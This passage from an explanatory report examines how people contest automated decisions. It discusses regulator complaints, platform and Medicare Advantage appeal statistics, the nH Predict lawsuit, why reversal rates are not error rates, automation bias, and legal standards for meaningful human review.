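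Residents elsewhere can request public records, speak at zoning and utility hearings, and in some cases challenge a permit in court if they live close enough for the data centre to affect them. They can win a smaller site or limits on noise and water use. A zoning board generally has no authority over what the AI inside will do, so a neighbour who objects to facial recognition has to raise that somewhere else.

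### Clearview AI and the fines it ignored

Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from websites and social networks so that police can search them for a face. Few of the people in the pictures have ever dealt with the company, but European regulators ruled in their favour. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. They also ordered it to stop collecting their residents' faces. France fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 for not obeying its order.

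The regulators could not collect from a company without assets in the EU. In October 2025, noyb instead filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who might face arrest if they travelled to Europe.

Outsiders got more in Illinois, where a state law lets people sue over the use of their biometric data without consent. In 2022, Clearview settled one case by agreeing to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies in the United States, though police can still search it. Another settlement, which a federal judge approved in March 2025, gave people in the database a 23% stake in the company because it could not afford to pay them outright. People who objected to being in the database now profit if Clearview grows.

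### Channels open to anyone

Complaining to a regulator is free and doesn't require a contract. In the EU, anyone can complain about the use of their own data, and Article 85 of the AI Act lets people complain even without a personal stake. A regulator can demand logs that Holmen will never see and order a change that protects everyone.

The main drawback is time. Norway's data-protection authority took 2,453 days to finish a case about advertising data from the dating app Grindr (Rijo, 2026, *Norway took 2,453 days on Xandr, then cut the fine*). The file recorded no step for 1,702 of those days, and the authority then reduced the fine because of its delay. noyb's *Privacy win* (2026) puts the result of the 2020 complaint at €8.5 million. A company that expects to wait nearly seven years for a ruling has little reason to act quickly.

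AI is making the queues longer. In December 2025, people used AI to write all or part of nearly half the complaints to the Norwegian authority, according to *KI-genererte klager presser Datatilsynet* (Mehammer, 2026). Contacts to the Irish regulator, which now has Holmen's case, rose by 45% in 2025. *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) reports that officials largely attribute the growth to chatbots that draft complaints. These chatbots help people who could never have written a complaint themselves, but a regulator with the same staff will take longer to answer each one.

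Reporting to an incident database takes less effort but is also less likely to bring a remedy. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and its editors decide whether to publish it. An entry won't restore an account or delete an image, and no company has to reply. Entries become more useful as they accumulate. If a lawyer for Lipps found earlier false matches there, the police could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the problem. But the entries rely heavily on news coverage, so a fraud warning that only Marta's neighbour suspects would probably never appear.

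Shayne Longpre and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They start from computer security, where companies have learned to accept reports of flaws from strangers and sometimes pay for them. Makers of general-purpose AI models, they argue, should do the same for a wider range of problems, including harmful or discriminatory answers. They want three changes:

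- a standard form for reporting a flaw, with enough detail for someone else to reproduce it;
- disclosure programmes at AI companies, with a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith;
- a shared centre that passes each report to every organisation it concerns.

The centre matters because models often share flaws. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot about 1,000 private people and it invents criminal convictions for five of them. She has measured the error rate that Holmen could not find out, and the centre could pass her report to other developers whose models might do the same. Today, running the test might break the company's terms of service, and she might not know whom to tell there.

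This comes closer than most channels to an objection to the system itself, and people can report a flaw without being its victim. But the developer can still decline to act, because the proposal gives nobody the power to order a repair. It also suits people who can reproduce a fault. Holmen could supply a screenshot, but the form would not get him a retraction, and the neighbour could not test a fraud model that only delivery companies can buy.

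## How many people object, and how often do they win?

The best figures on appeals come from social media platforms in the EU and health insurers in the United States, both of which have to publish some of their results. Neither set of figures separates decisions made by software from those made by people, so they describe how appeals work, not how accurate any AI model is. People usually quote the reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions changed in favour of the person who appealed.

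### Appeals to platforms in the EU

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports European Commission figures published in February 2026. Users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms had reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. These decisions ranged from making a post less visible to closing an account, so the 30% is a poor guide to whether someone like Ryan, the former teacher who lost his Instagram account, would win an appeal.

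Many of the fifty million corrections would probably not have happened without a complaint system. But we can't work out what share of users complain from the Commission's figure without also knowing how many decisions users could have contested but didn't.

Far fewer disputes reach the independent bodies that the Digital Services Act lets users turn to. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were eligible, and by the end of March it had decided more than 10,200 of these, in 65 days on average.

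| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Centre saw the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Centre saw the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default ruling for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre disagreed with platforms in 59% of the 2,907 cases in which it saw the content. This headline figure excludes default rulings, which the Centre can issue for the user when a platform fails to send the content within 30 days. Including them would raise users' win rate to 88%, but nobody had checked whether the user broke the rules in most of those wins. The default rulings are evidence that platforms often don't cooperate, but they don't show whether the platforms' decisions were wrong.

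The 59% also comes mostly from cases in which someone wanted the platform to take down a post it had left up. The Centre reviewed more than 2,100 of these and sided with the complainant in 63%. Three campaign groups that monitor hate speech brought over 1,000 of them and won 68%, presumably because they know the platforms' rules and choose clear examples. Users who wanted a removed post back won 52% of nearly 600 reviewed cases, and those who wanted an account back won 35% of fewer than 150. Overall, users won just under half of the reviewed cases in which a platform had acted against them.

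#### Why so few account closures get examined

Users have sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts since June 2025. More than 5,000 were eligible, and the Centre had examined fewer than 3% of those by the end of March 2026. To review a suspension, the Centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it, or send the biography from the user's profile instead. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

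The 35% therefore comes from a small group of cases that the platforms, in effect, selected. If platforms find it easier to produce a post that plainly broke the rules, the bans they didn't document may be wrong more often. But the gaps could also come from poor record-keeping, and the missing cases might then be no different from the rest. The figures for single platforms are even less certain. The Centre overturned six of 20 Instagram suspensions, and even if those 20 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

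The Centre doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation or child sexual abuse material, so a user in the EU who faced the same accusation as Ryan would probably have to find another body or go to court.

Winning doesn't always bring the account back, because the rulings aren't binding. Appeals Centre Europe has no consistent data on whether platforms follow them, but User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, tracks compliance. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded. In 66% of the cases where it needed to see restricted content, however, it had to decide without the necessary information. Users got what they had asked for in 69% of cases against TikTok and in fewer than 7% against Meta.

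Two of the article's five writers work for User Rights, and the other three for a company that sells moderation software and advice. All five have an interest in showing that the system is useful, but that wouldn't explain such a large gap between TikTok and Meta.

### Denials by US health insurers

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members now get their cover through private plans called Medicare Advantage. The insurer receives a fixed amount for each member, so it can make more money by paying for less care. It often requires prior authorisation, meaning it must approve a treatment before the patient receives it.

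The most complete recent figures are for 2024 and come from KFF, a US health-policy research organisation. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed. That works out to about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million denials.

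The newest figures, from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), are a denial rate of 12% and a reversal rate of 67% for 2025. They cover only non-urgent requests to six large insurers, which together have 69% of Medicare Advantage members, so the difference from the earlier figures doesn't mean that appeals became harder to win. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate an appeal rate from these figures.

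KFF found lower reversal rates in privately managed Medicaid plans (47%) and in plans that people buy through the federal insurance marketplace (43%). One possible reason is that when a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) adds that losing in front of that reviewer hurts a plan's public quality rating. An insurer may therefore prefer to reverse a denial before it reaches the reviewer. This helps the patients who appeal, but it means that a reversal isn't necessarily an admission of error. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the appeal included a document that was missing from the doctor's first request.

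#### Care after a hospital stay

The US health department's inspector general, which audits federal health programmes, looked at more expensive care in June 2024. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2026), covers requests to 19 insurers for a place in a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after leaving hospital. KFF compares the results with those for two more intensive kinds of care.

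| Where the patient would go | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |

Appeals succeeded less often where people appealed more often. We would expect this if patients with the strongest cases appeal first and those with weaker cases follow. But these places treat different patients under different medical criteria, which may explain the pattern instead.

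A very high reversal rate can cost an insurer little. Suppose it wrongly refuses 1,000 nursing stays at $16,000 each, about Medicare's average payment per stay in 2023. If patients appeal 18% of the refusals and win 95% of the appeals, the insurer pays for 171 stays and avoids paying for 829. That saves it about $13 million, minus the cost of any cheaper care it provides instead.

### The alleged 90% error rate of nH Predict

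Half of the nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's review went through naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. naviHealth's nH Predict tool is the subject of the class action in which UnitedHealth tried to limit the evidence it had to hand over.

Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, describes the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). The first plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need.

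The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, a number widely repeated in the news and on social media. Potter explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that according to the complaint only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, patients appealed 200 of every 100,000 denials and won 180 of those appeals. Because no one appealed the other 99,800, the tool's error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to almost 100%.

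The 0.2% figure also warrants some caution, because the inspector general found that patients appealed 18% of denials for nursing facilities. The 18% covers admission to a facility, whereas Lokken's case is about how long the insurer keeps paying, but such a large gap suggests that the two figures also count appeals differently.

A spokesperson for naviHealth told Bloomberg Law that the lawsuit had no merit and that the company did not use the model to decide on coverage, according to The Hospitalist. UnitedHealth has taken the same position in court. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves that question for later, but it cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a reason to investigate,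 but it doesn't show how much of the change was due to the tool and how much to the company's other policies.

#### Where the case stands

The judge dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to proceed. UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide on claims, so the plaintiffs have to prove that software took over that job. Either side could win regardless of how often the tool was wrong, so the case may end without anyone establishing its error rate.

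In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's internal AI board supervised it. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code, data and rules, which someone would need to test the tool's predictions.

In their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs also argue that members overpaid for a plan that didn't provide the review it promised. On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine (*Minute Entry*, 2026). This doctrine generally stops courts from reopening prices that a regulator has approved.

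The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the class, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota set these dates in May in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), but they may move because in September the court asked both sides to propose further extensions.

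### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

People who appeal differ from people who don't, a problem statisticians call selection. A patient is more likely to appeal if she has good evidence, a doctor willing to write letters, and a lot to lose. A user who knows his post broke the rules may not bother. If these were the only differences, unappealed decisions would be wrong less often than appealed ones.

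But people also don't appeal for reasons unrelated to the merits of their case. Many drop out at one of the five steps before anyone hears their objection, and some accept whatever the insurer offers because they need a nursing bed this week. A low appeal rate is therefore not evidence that people are satisfied.

A formula keeps the two groups apart. Let *D* be the number of denials, *a* the share that people appeal, *r* the reversal rate, and *w* the share of unappealed denials that are wrong. Then:

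total wrong = *D*[*ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*]

Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, people appeal 10% of them, and 80% of the appeals succeed. The insurer corrects 8,000 denials. If 20% of the 90,000 unappealed denials are also wrong, 18,000 errors remain uncorrected. In total, 26,000 denials, or 26%, were wrong, and appeals corrected fewer than a third of them.

The insurer's published figures would look the same whatever the value of *w*:

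| Unappealed denials that are wrong (*w*) | Errors corrected | Errors left standing | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8,000 | 1,800 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 8,000 | 18,000 | 26% |
| 50% | 8,000 | 45,000 | 53% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 72,000 | 80% |

The error rate equals the reversal rate only in the last row, where the people who appealed were no more likely to be right than those who didn't. Anyone who calls a 90% reversal rate a 90% error rate is assuming the same was true of the people who appealed.

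The formula also assumes, not quite accurately, that every reversal corrects a real error and that every rejected appeal deserved to fail. Suppose a quarter of the 8,000 reversals were concessions an insurer made to avoid the independent reviewer, and a fifth of the 2,000 rejected appeals should have succeeded, as Ryan's first one should have. The total number of wrong denials would fall from 26,000 to 24,400. Lowering *w* from 20% to 10% would remove 9,000. So when few people appeal, it matters much more to find out what happened to those who didn't than to settle whether each reversal was deserved.

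Comparisons between companies have the same problem. In 2024, the Medicare Advantage insurer Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials, while Kaiser reversed 51%. Centene may make worse first decisions or be more generous to people who appeal. Kaiser's patients appealed only 1.6% of denials, so its reversal rate covers very few of its denials.

### Checking the decisions that nobody appealed

To measure *w*, independent experts have to re-decide a random sample of unappealed decisions. The HHS Office of Inspector General did nearly this for Medicare Advantage, but sampled from all denials, whether or not anyone had appealed. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes the method.

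Fifteen of the largest insurers issued 12,273 prior authorisation denials in the first week of June 2019. The auditors drew 250 at random and removed those that didn't fit the study. Specialists in Medicare's rules checked each remaining file, and doctors read the medical records when the dispute was about whether the patient needed the treatment. If a doctor thought the treatment was needed, a panel of three doctors had to agree before the auditors counted the denial as wrong.

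The auditors estimated that about 13 of every 100 denials were for care that met Medicare's rules. Insurers corrected about 3 of these within three months, leaving 10 in place. Most people who were wrongly denied care didn't appeal, but in the sample, insurers reversed every wrong denial that somebody did appeal.

This gives a rough value of *w*. If people appealed 7.5% of denials, the rate KFF gives for 2019, the 10 remaining errors were among 92.5 unappealed denials, so *w* was about 11%. The reversal rate that year was over 80%. If *w* was still 11% in 2024, about 400,000 of that year's unappealed denials were wrong, slightly more than the number insurers reversed. But the sample was small, and *w* may have changed because stricter rules have required insurers to follow Medicare's own criteria since 2024.

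An appeal rate of 7.5% and a reversal rate of 80% mean that insurers reversed about 6% of all denials on appeal. The audit found that only 3% of denials were both wrong and reversed, so perhaps half of the reversals were of denials that had been reasonable on the evidence available at the time. The two figures cover somewhat different insurers and periods, so this is only a hint.

#### Wrong by whose rules?

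One insurer refused to pay for a walker, estimated at $112, for a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome. The patient already had a cane, and the insurer's rules allowed only one walking aid every five years. The insurer had followed its rule, but the rule was stricter than Medicare's, which has no such limit. The doctors agreed that the patient couldn't walk safely with only a cane.

In several of the denials, insurers had applied their own criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a scan. The agency that runs Medicare told the auditors that insurers could add criteria if these were based on evidence and didn't contradict Medicare's. The auditors couldn't tell whether the agency would have allowed some of the denials they counted as errors. If they had checked only whether insurers followed their own rules, they would have found a lower error rate.

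#### Michigan's very different result

The reviews of Michigan's unemployment software found the opposite. Few of the accused appealed, and those who did usually won, but 85% of all the cases the computer had decided alone were also wrong. Most of the people in those cases had probably never appealed, so here *w* must have been close to the reversal rate.

In Medicare Advantage, the people who appealed were much more likely to be right than the people who didn't. In Michigan, there was little difference, because nearly all of the software's accusations were wrong. So no single rule can estimate the error rate from the reversal rate in both cases.

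A platform could run the same kind of audit at little expense. If reviewers checked a random sample of 1,000 unappealed account closures and found 200 to be wrong, the true error rate among such closures would probably be between 17.5% and 22.5%. Even a platform that had closed millions of accounts would hardly need a larger sample. But the reviewers would need to see the post behind each closure, and the platforms have failed to give Appeals Centre Europe that content in nearly all of its eligible account disputes.

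## Does review by a person make an objection meaningful?

Auditing a sample of unappealed decisions works only if the auditors can recognise a wrong one, and appeals depend on the same skill. Most laws and company policies rely on a person having it, but people who check software's output before a deployer acts on it often miss mistakes. People who reconsider a decision after an objection have a better chance of correcting a mistake if they have new evidence and the power to change the result.

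### How review becomes a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to give a computer's output more weight than it deserves. It can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm. Much of the early research concerned pilots and other people who supervise machines. In a 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions did not prevent it. People monitored machines less carefully when other tasks competed for their attention.

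Working conditions can have the same effect on a reviewer who isn't biased. Suppose Marta's platform employs a reviewer to check account closures and expects her to finish 200 cases in a shift of 450 working minutes. Confirming a closure takes a minute and a half. Overriding one takes 12 minutes, because the reviewer has to write down her reasons and get a supervisor's approval. She can override at most 14 cases and still meet her target. If the software is wrong about 40 of the 200 drivers, she has to confirm at least 26 wrongful closures to meet the target, even if she spots every mistake.

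Disagreeing is also riskier for her than agreeing. If she keeps a real thief's account open, she may be blamed for the next missing parcel. If she confirms the closure of an honest driver's account, she may never learn of the mistake, since few people appeal. If her screen shows only the score and the location log, she also has little reason to doubt either.

In 2019 Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, called this arrangement "quasi-automation". People serve as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism in an otherwise completely automated decision-making system" (quoted in SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act*, 2026). The decision legally counts as human, but the software still determines it.

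Amazon's productivity tracking shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether human review is meaningful. In 2018 a lawyer for the company told the US labour board that its system generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon later denied that it dismissed anyone automatically and said that supervisors could override the system. SmarterArticles reports that about 300 full-time workers at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse, which had about 2,500, lost their jobs for inefficiency in just over a year. Knowing that supervisors could override the system is of little use unless we also know how often they did.

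When such a system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if that person had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator absorbs the blame in a way that protects the technology. If a newspaper asked about Marta, the platform could answer that a trained employee had confirmed the closure, even though that employee had 90 seconds and a target to meet.

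### What happens when people check AI recommendations

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, recently studied employers that used software to score job applicants. It concluded that the employers need more safeguards than they appear to have, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

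The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence pointed to fully automated decisions in practice, although most of the employers thought their managers made the decisions and the scores only supported them. In its case study, software marks each candidate green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review all the scores but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them, so the people most likely to object don't get a real review. The regulator treats those rejections as fully automated, even though a person makes the final click.

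The ICO "frequently" saw signs of this behaviour but gives no percentage, so its findings are better evidence of how review fails than of how often it does. Employers' own accounts vary widely. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government study in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output and only 2% reported no oversight. When Zinc, a background-checking company, surveyed 1,000 human-resources and recruitment professionals, 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The surveys covered different groups and uses of AI, but the 84% figure does not prove that someone considers each rejection.

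Experiments can measure the problem more precisely because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong or biased. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations. They controlled the quality of the CVs and used names and memberships to suggest race. People who worked without AI, or with AI that had no racial preference, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed the bias.

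Professional training gives only limited protection against bad AI advice. In a 2025 randomised trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with access to advice from a language model. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases and scored 73% on average, while those who received error-free advice scored 85%. The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with any benefit from good advice.

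Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience reduced the effect, but the most experienced readers still fell from 82% to 46%.

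### When reviewers catch mistakes

None of those experiments gave the reviewer an objection to consider. People do better when they have information the software lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compared those scores with the correct ones. Staff, who had heard the caller and could look at other records, were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

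Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and found no greater tendency to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had made them more careful. These results suggest that a reviewer would be no more critical of a human expert's written advice than of an algorithm's.

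An objection can warn the reviewer that a decision may be wrong and provide new information. Idaho's staff raised 62% of the care budgets they reconsidered, and US Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 80% of the denials that people appealed. Appealed cases are a selected group, so these numbers don't measure reviewers' skill, but they show that some organisations change many decisions when someone challenges them.

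### Overrides that make decisions worse

A reviewer can also replace a correct output with a mistake. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied US judges who received an algorithm's recommendations when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), they estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that for most of these judges, the overrides were no better than random. The other 10% improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They appeared to make better use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

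Reviewers can also add their own bias. In a 2019 online experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, participants predicted whether defendants would offend again or miss a court date. Showing them an algorithm's risk score led to higher predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. Checking the algorithm for bias before using it would not have revealed this effect, because it arose from how people responded to the scores.

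Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone, with a standardised difference of −0.23, which is usually considered small. Adding a person tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. As AI systems improve, a second opinion from someone who reads the same file is therefore more likely to lower accuracy. But a reviewer who calls Marta or opens her photographs has evidence that the software never had.

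### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise software. Green argues that most people cannot provide the supervision these policies require. The policies can then do harm, because an agency may justify a flawed or controversial algorithm by promising that a human will make the final decision. The promise reassures the public without fixing the algorithm and shifts the blame to front-line staff.

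Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine that justification and reject it.

Fraud findings by Michigan's unemployment agency were wrong less often when staff had played some part, but the agency still overturned nearly half of those findings that it reviewed. If a rule had required staff involvement in every case, the agency could have called its system supervised even though perhaps half its accusations were wrong.

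The argument is weaker against review that follows an objection. Someone who has lost benefits needs a person to hear her evidence now, even if the agency should never have bought the software. Abolishing human review might also lead an agency to automate everything rather than abandon the software.

Under Britain's old Article 22, organisations had a reason to put a person into the process, because a fully automated decision needed special justification. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, argues that the 2025 reform largely removes this reason, except where decisions use sensitive data. People can still demand a review after the decision.

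A job applicant may be better off with an openly automated rejection that they can really appeal than with a superficial review by a manager. The ICO lets employers choose between involving a person properly in the decision about every candidate and accepting that they are automating decisions and providing the right to contest them.

### How legal texts define real review

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea that a person should be involved to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing to assess someone's behaviour. The later EU guidelines on the GDPR, which Shoosmiths quotes, require the person's involvement to be more than "a token gesture" and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

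Regulators and lawmakers have since added detail. The table compares the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), with the definition in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* and the test in California's privacy rules, as quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025).

| | UK draft guidance | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can alter the decision | Can approve, modify or override it | Can make or change it |
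| Evidence | Relevant data and factors behind the decision | Relevant, available primary evidence | The output and other relevant information |
| Knowledge | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Training, and information about the output's purpose, limits and main factors | How to interpret and use the output |
| Independence from the output | Real influence, not a token gesture | No defaulting to the output | Own analysis of the output |
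| Effect of real review before the decision | Rules on automated decisions don't apply | Law may still apply | Rules on automated decisions don't apply |

Colorado's phrase "primary evidence" is the most useful to someone like Marta, at least for decisions the law covers. Her photographs and the original location records would probably qualify, but a reviewer who reads only the fraud score has not looked at primary evidence. The evidence must also be "available", and the definition doesn't specify how hard the reviewer has to look for it. Colorado's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules that clarify the right to review.

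The British guidance is stricter about coverage. A person has to apply the criteria to every decision before the organisation acts on it. However, one of the ICO's examples sets a low standard for evidence. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But if the clock was wrong, the manager would be reading the same wrong times, and the example doesn't require the manager to talk to the employee. California's SB 947 has the same weakness.

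The regulator expects more when somebody has challenged an automated decision. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the reviewer should have the original facts and all the relevant data, and must consider any new evidence from the person affected. The guidance also tells organisations to monitor the results, because the system may need repair if reviewers often change decisions on appeal. If an organisation follows this advice, an individual objection can lead to a change in the rule. The guidance was not final in November 2026, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed it as forthcoming.

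According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated decision-making under the microscope*, California uses nearly the same three-part test for the person who hears an appeal. A reviewer could meet the test with a day's training and access to the file.

The last row of the table matters most to deployers, who in Britain and California can gain by exaggerating how much their reviewers do. Colorado has no general exemption for human review, but ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that a deployer might still avoid the law if a person reviews every output and its inputs and applies independent judgement. The deployer could then argue that the software did not "materially influence" the result.

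### How to test a reviewer

None of the three definitions sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of cases per day. The ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditing AI systems, comes closer by calling for manageable caseloads, independent reviewers and a log of every override with its reasons. An outsider with access to a deployer's records could check five things:

- authority: whether reviewers have reversed decisions without first getting permission, and what happened to them afterwards;
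- time: how many minutes reviewers spend on a case, compared with someone who decides a similar case from scratch;
- independent evidence: whether case files contain anything the software didn't use, such as a photograph or a note of a phone call;
- training: how many deliberately planted errors reviewers catch;
- disagreement: how often each reviewer departs from the output, and for what reasons.

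Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's early advice that reviewers must be confident they won't suffer for overriding the software. If reviewers routinely agree with the software and can't show that they assessed the cases, the law may treat the decisions as fully automated.

A disagreement rate can be misleading by itself, though. In this invented example, software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong.

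| Reviewer | Outputs overridden | Errors corrected | New errors added | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Anna | 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Ben | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Carla | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

Anna and Ben each override 10% of the software's decisions, but Anna corrects most of its errors while Ben nearly doubles them. Carla never changes a correct decision to a wrong one, but she leaves 90 people with a wrong decision. A manager who set a 10% target for overrides would approve of Ben's work and ask Carla to override more decisions.

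The deployer needs cases with known answers to tell these reviewers apart. It could ask experts to decide a random sample of cases using the original evidence, without seeing what the software or the reviewer chose. It can then compare the software's error rate with how often the reviewer overrides it. If the experts find that 20% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer overrides only 2%, the reviewer has corrected at most a tenth of the errors.

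Planting known errors is quicker. If a reviewer catches 10 of 50 planted errors, the true detection rate for errors of that type is probably between 11% and 33%. The planted cases have to resemble ordinary ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. The deployer also has to remove them before they affect anyone. The ICO suggests a related exercise, "mystery shopping", to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

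### Could another AI system be the reviewer?

All three legal texts require review by a person, so an AI system cannot replace the human reviewer where those rights apply. It can still help the reviewer or handle objections that no such law covers. Meta has refused some appeals within minutes, which suggests that software may already be deciding some of its appeals.

Cost is a good argument for using AI. Human review of all 20,000 monthly refusals at the invented lender would cost $600,000. If an AI system could review them for 50 cents each, the total would be $10,000. The lender could then check every refusal without waiting for an appeal, which would help the many people who never object. An AI reviewer would also answer quickly, and fatigue or worry about a supervisor's reaction would not affect its decisions.

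An AI reviewer might also be more consistent than a person, although a language model can give a different answer when someone rewords the same appeal. Consistency helps only if the standard is right. The deployer writes the AI reviewer's instructions and could tell it to uphold every closure with a score above 0.8.

A greater problem is that two AI systems may make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with a similar design tended to make more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

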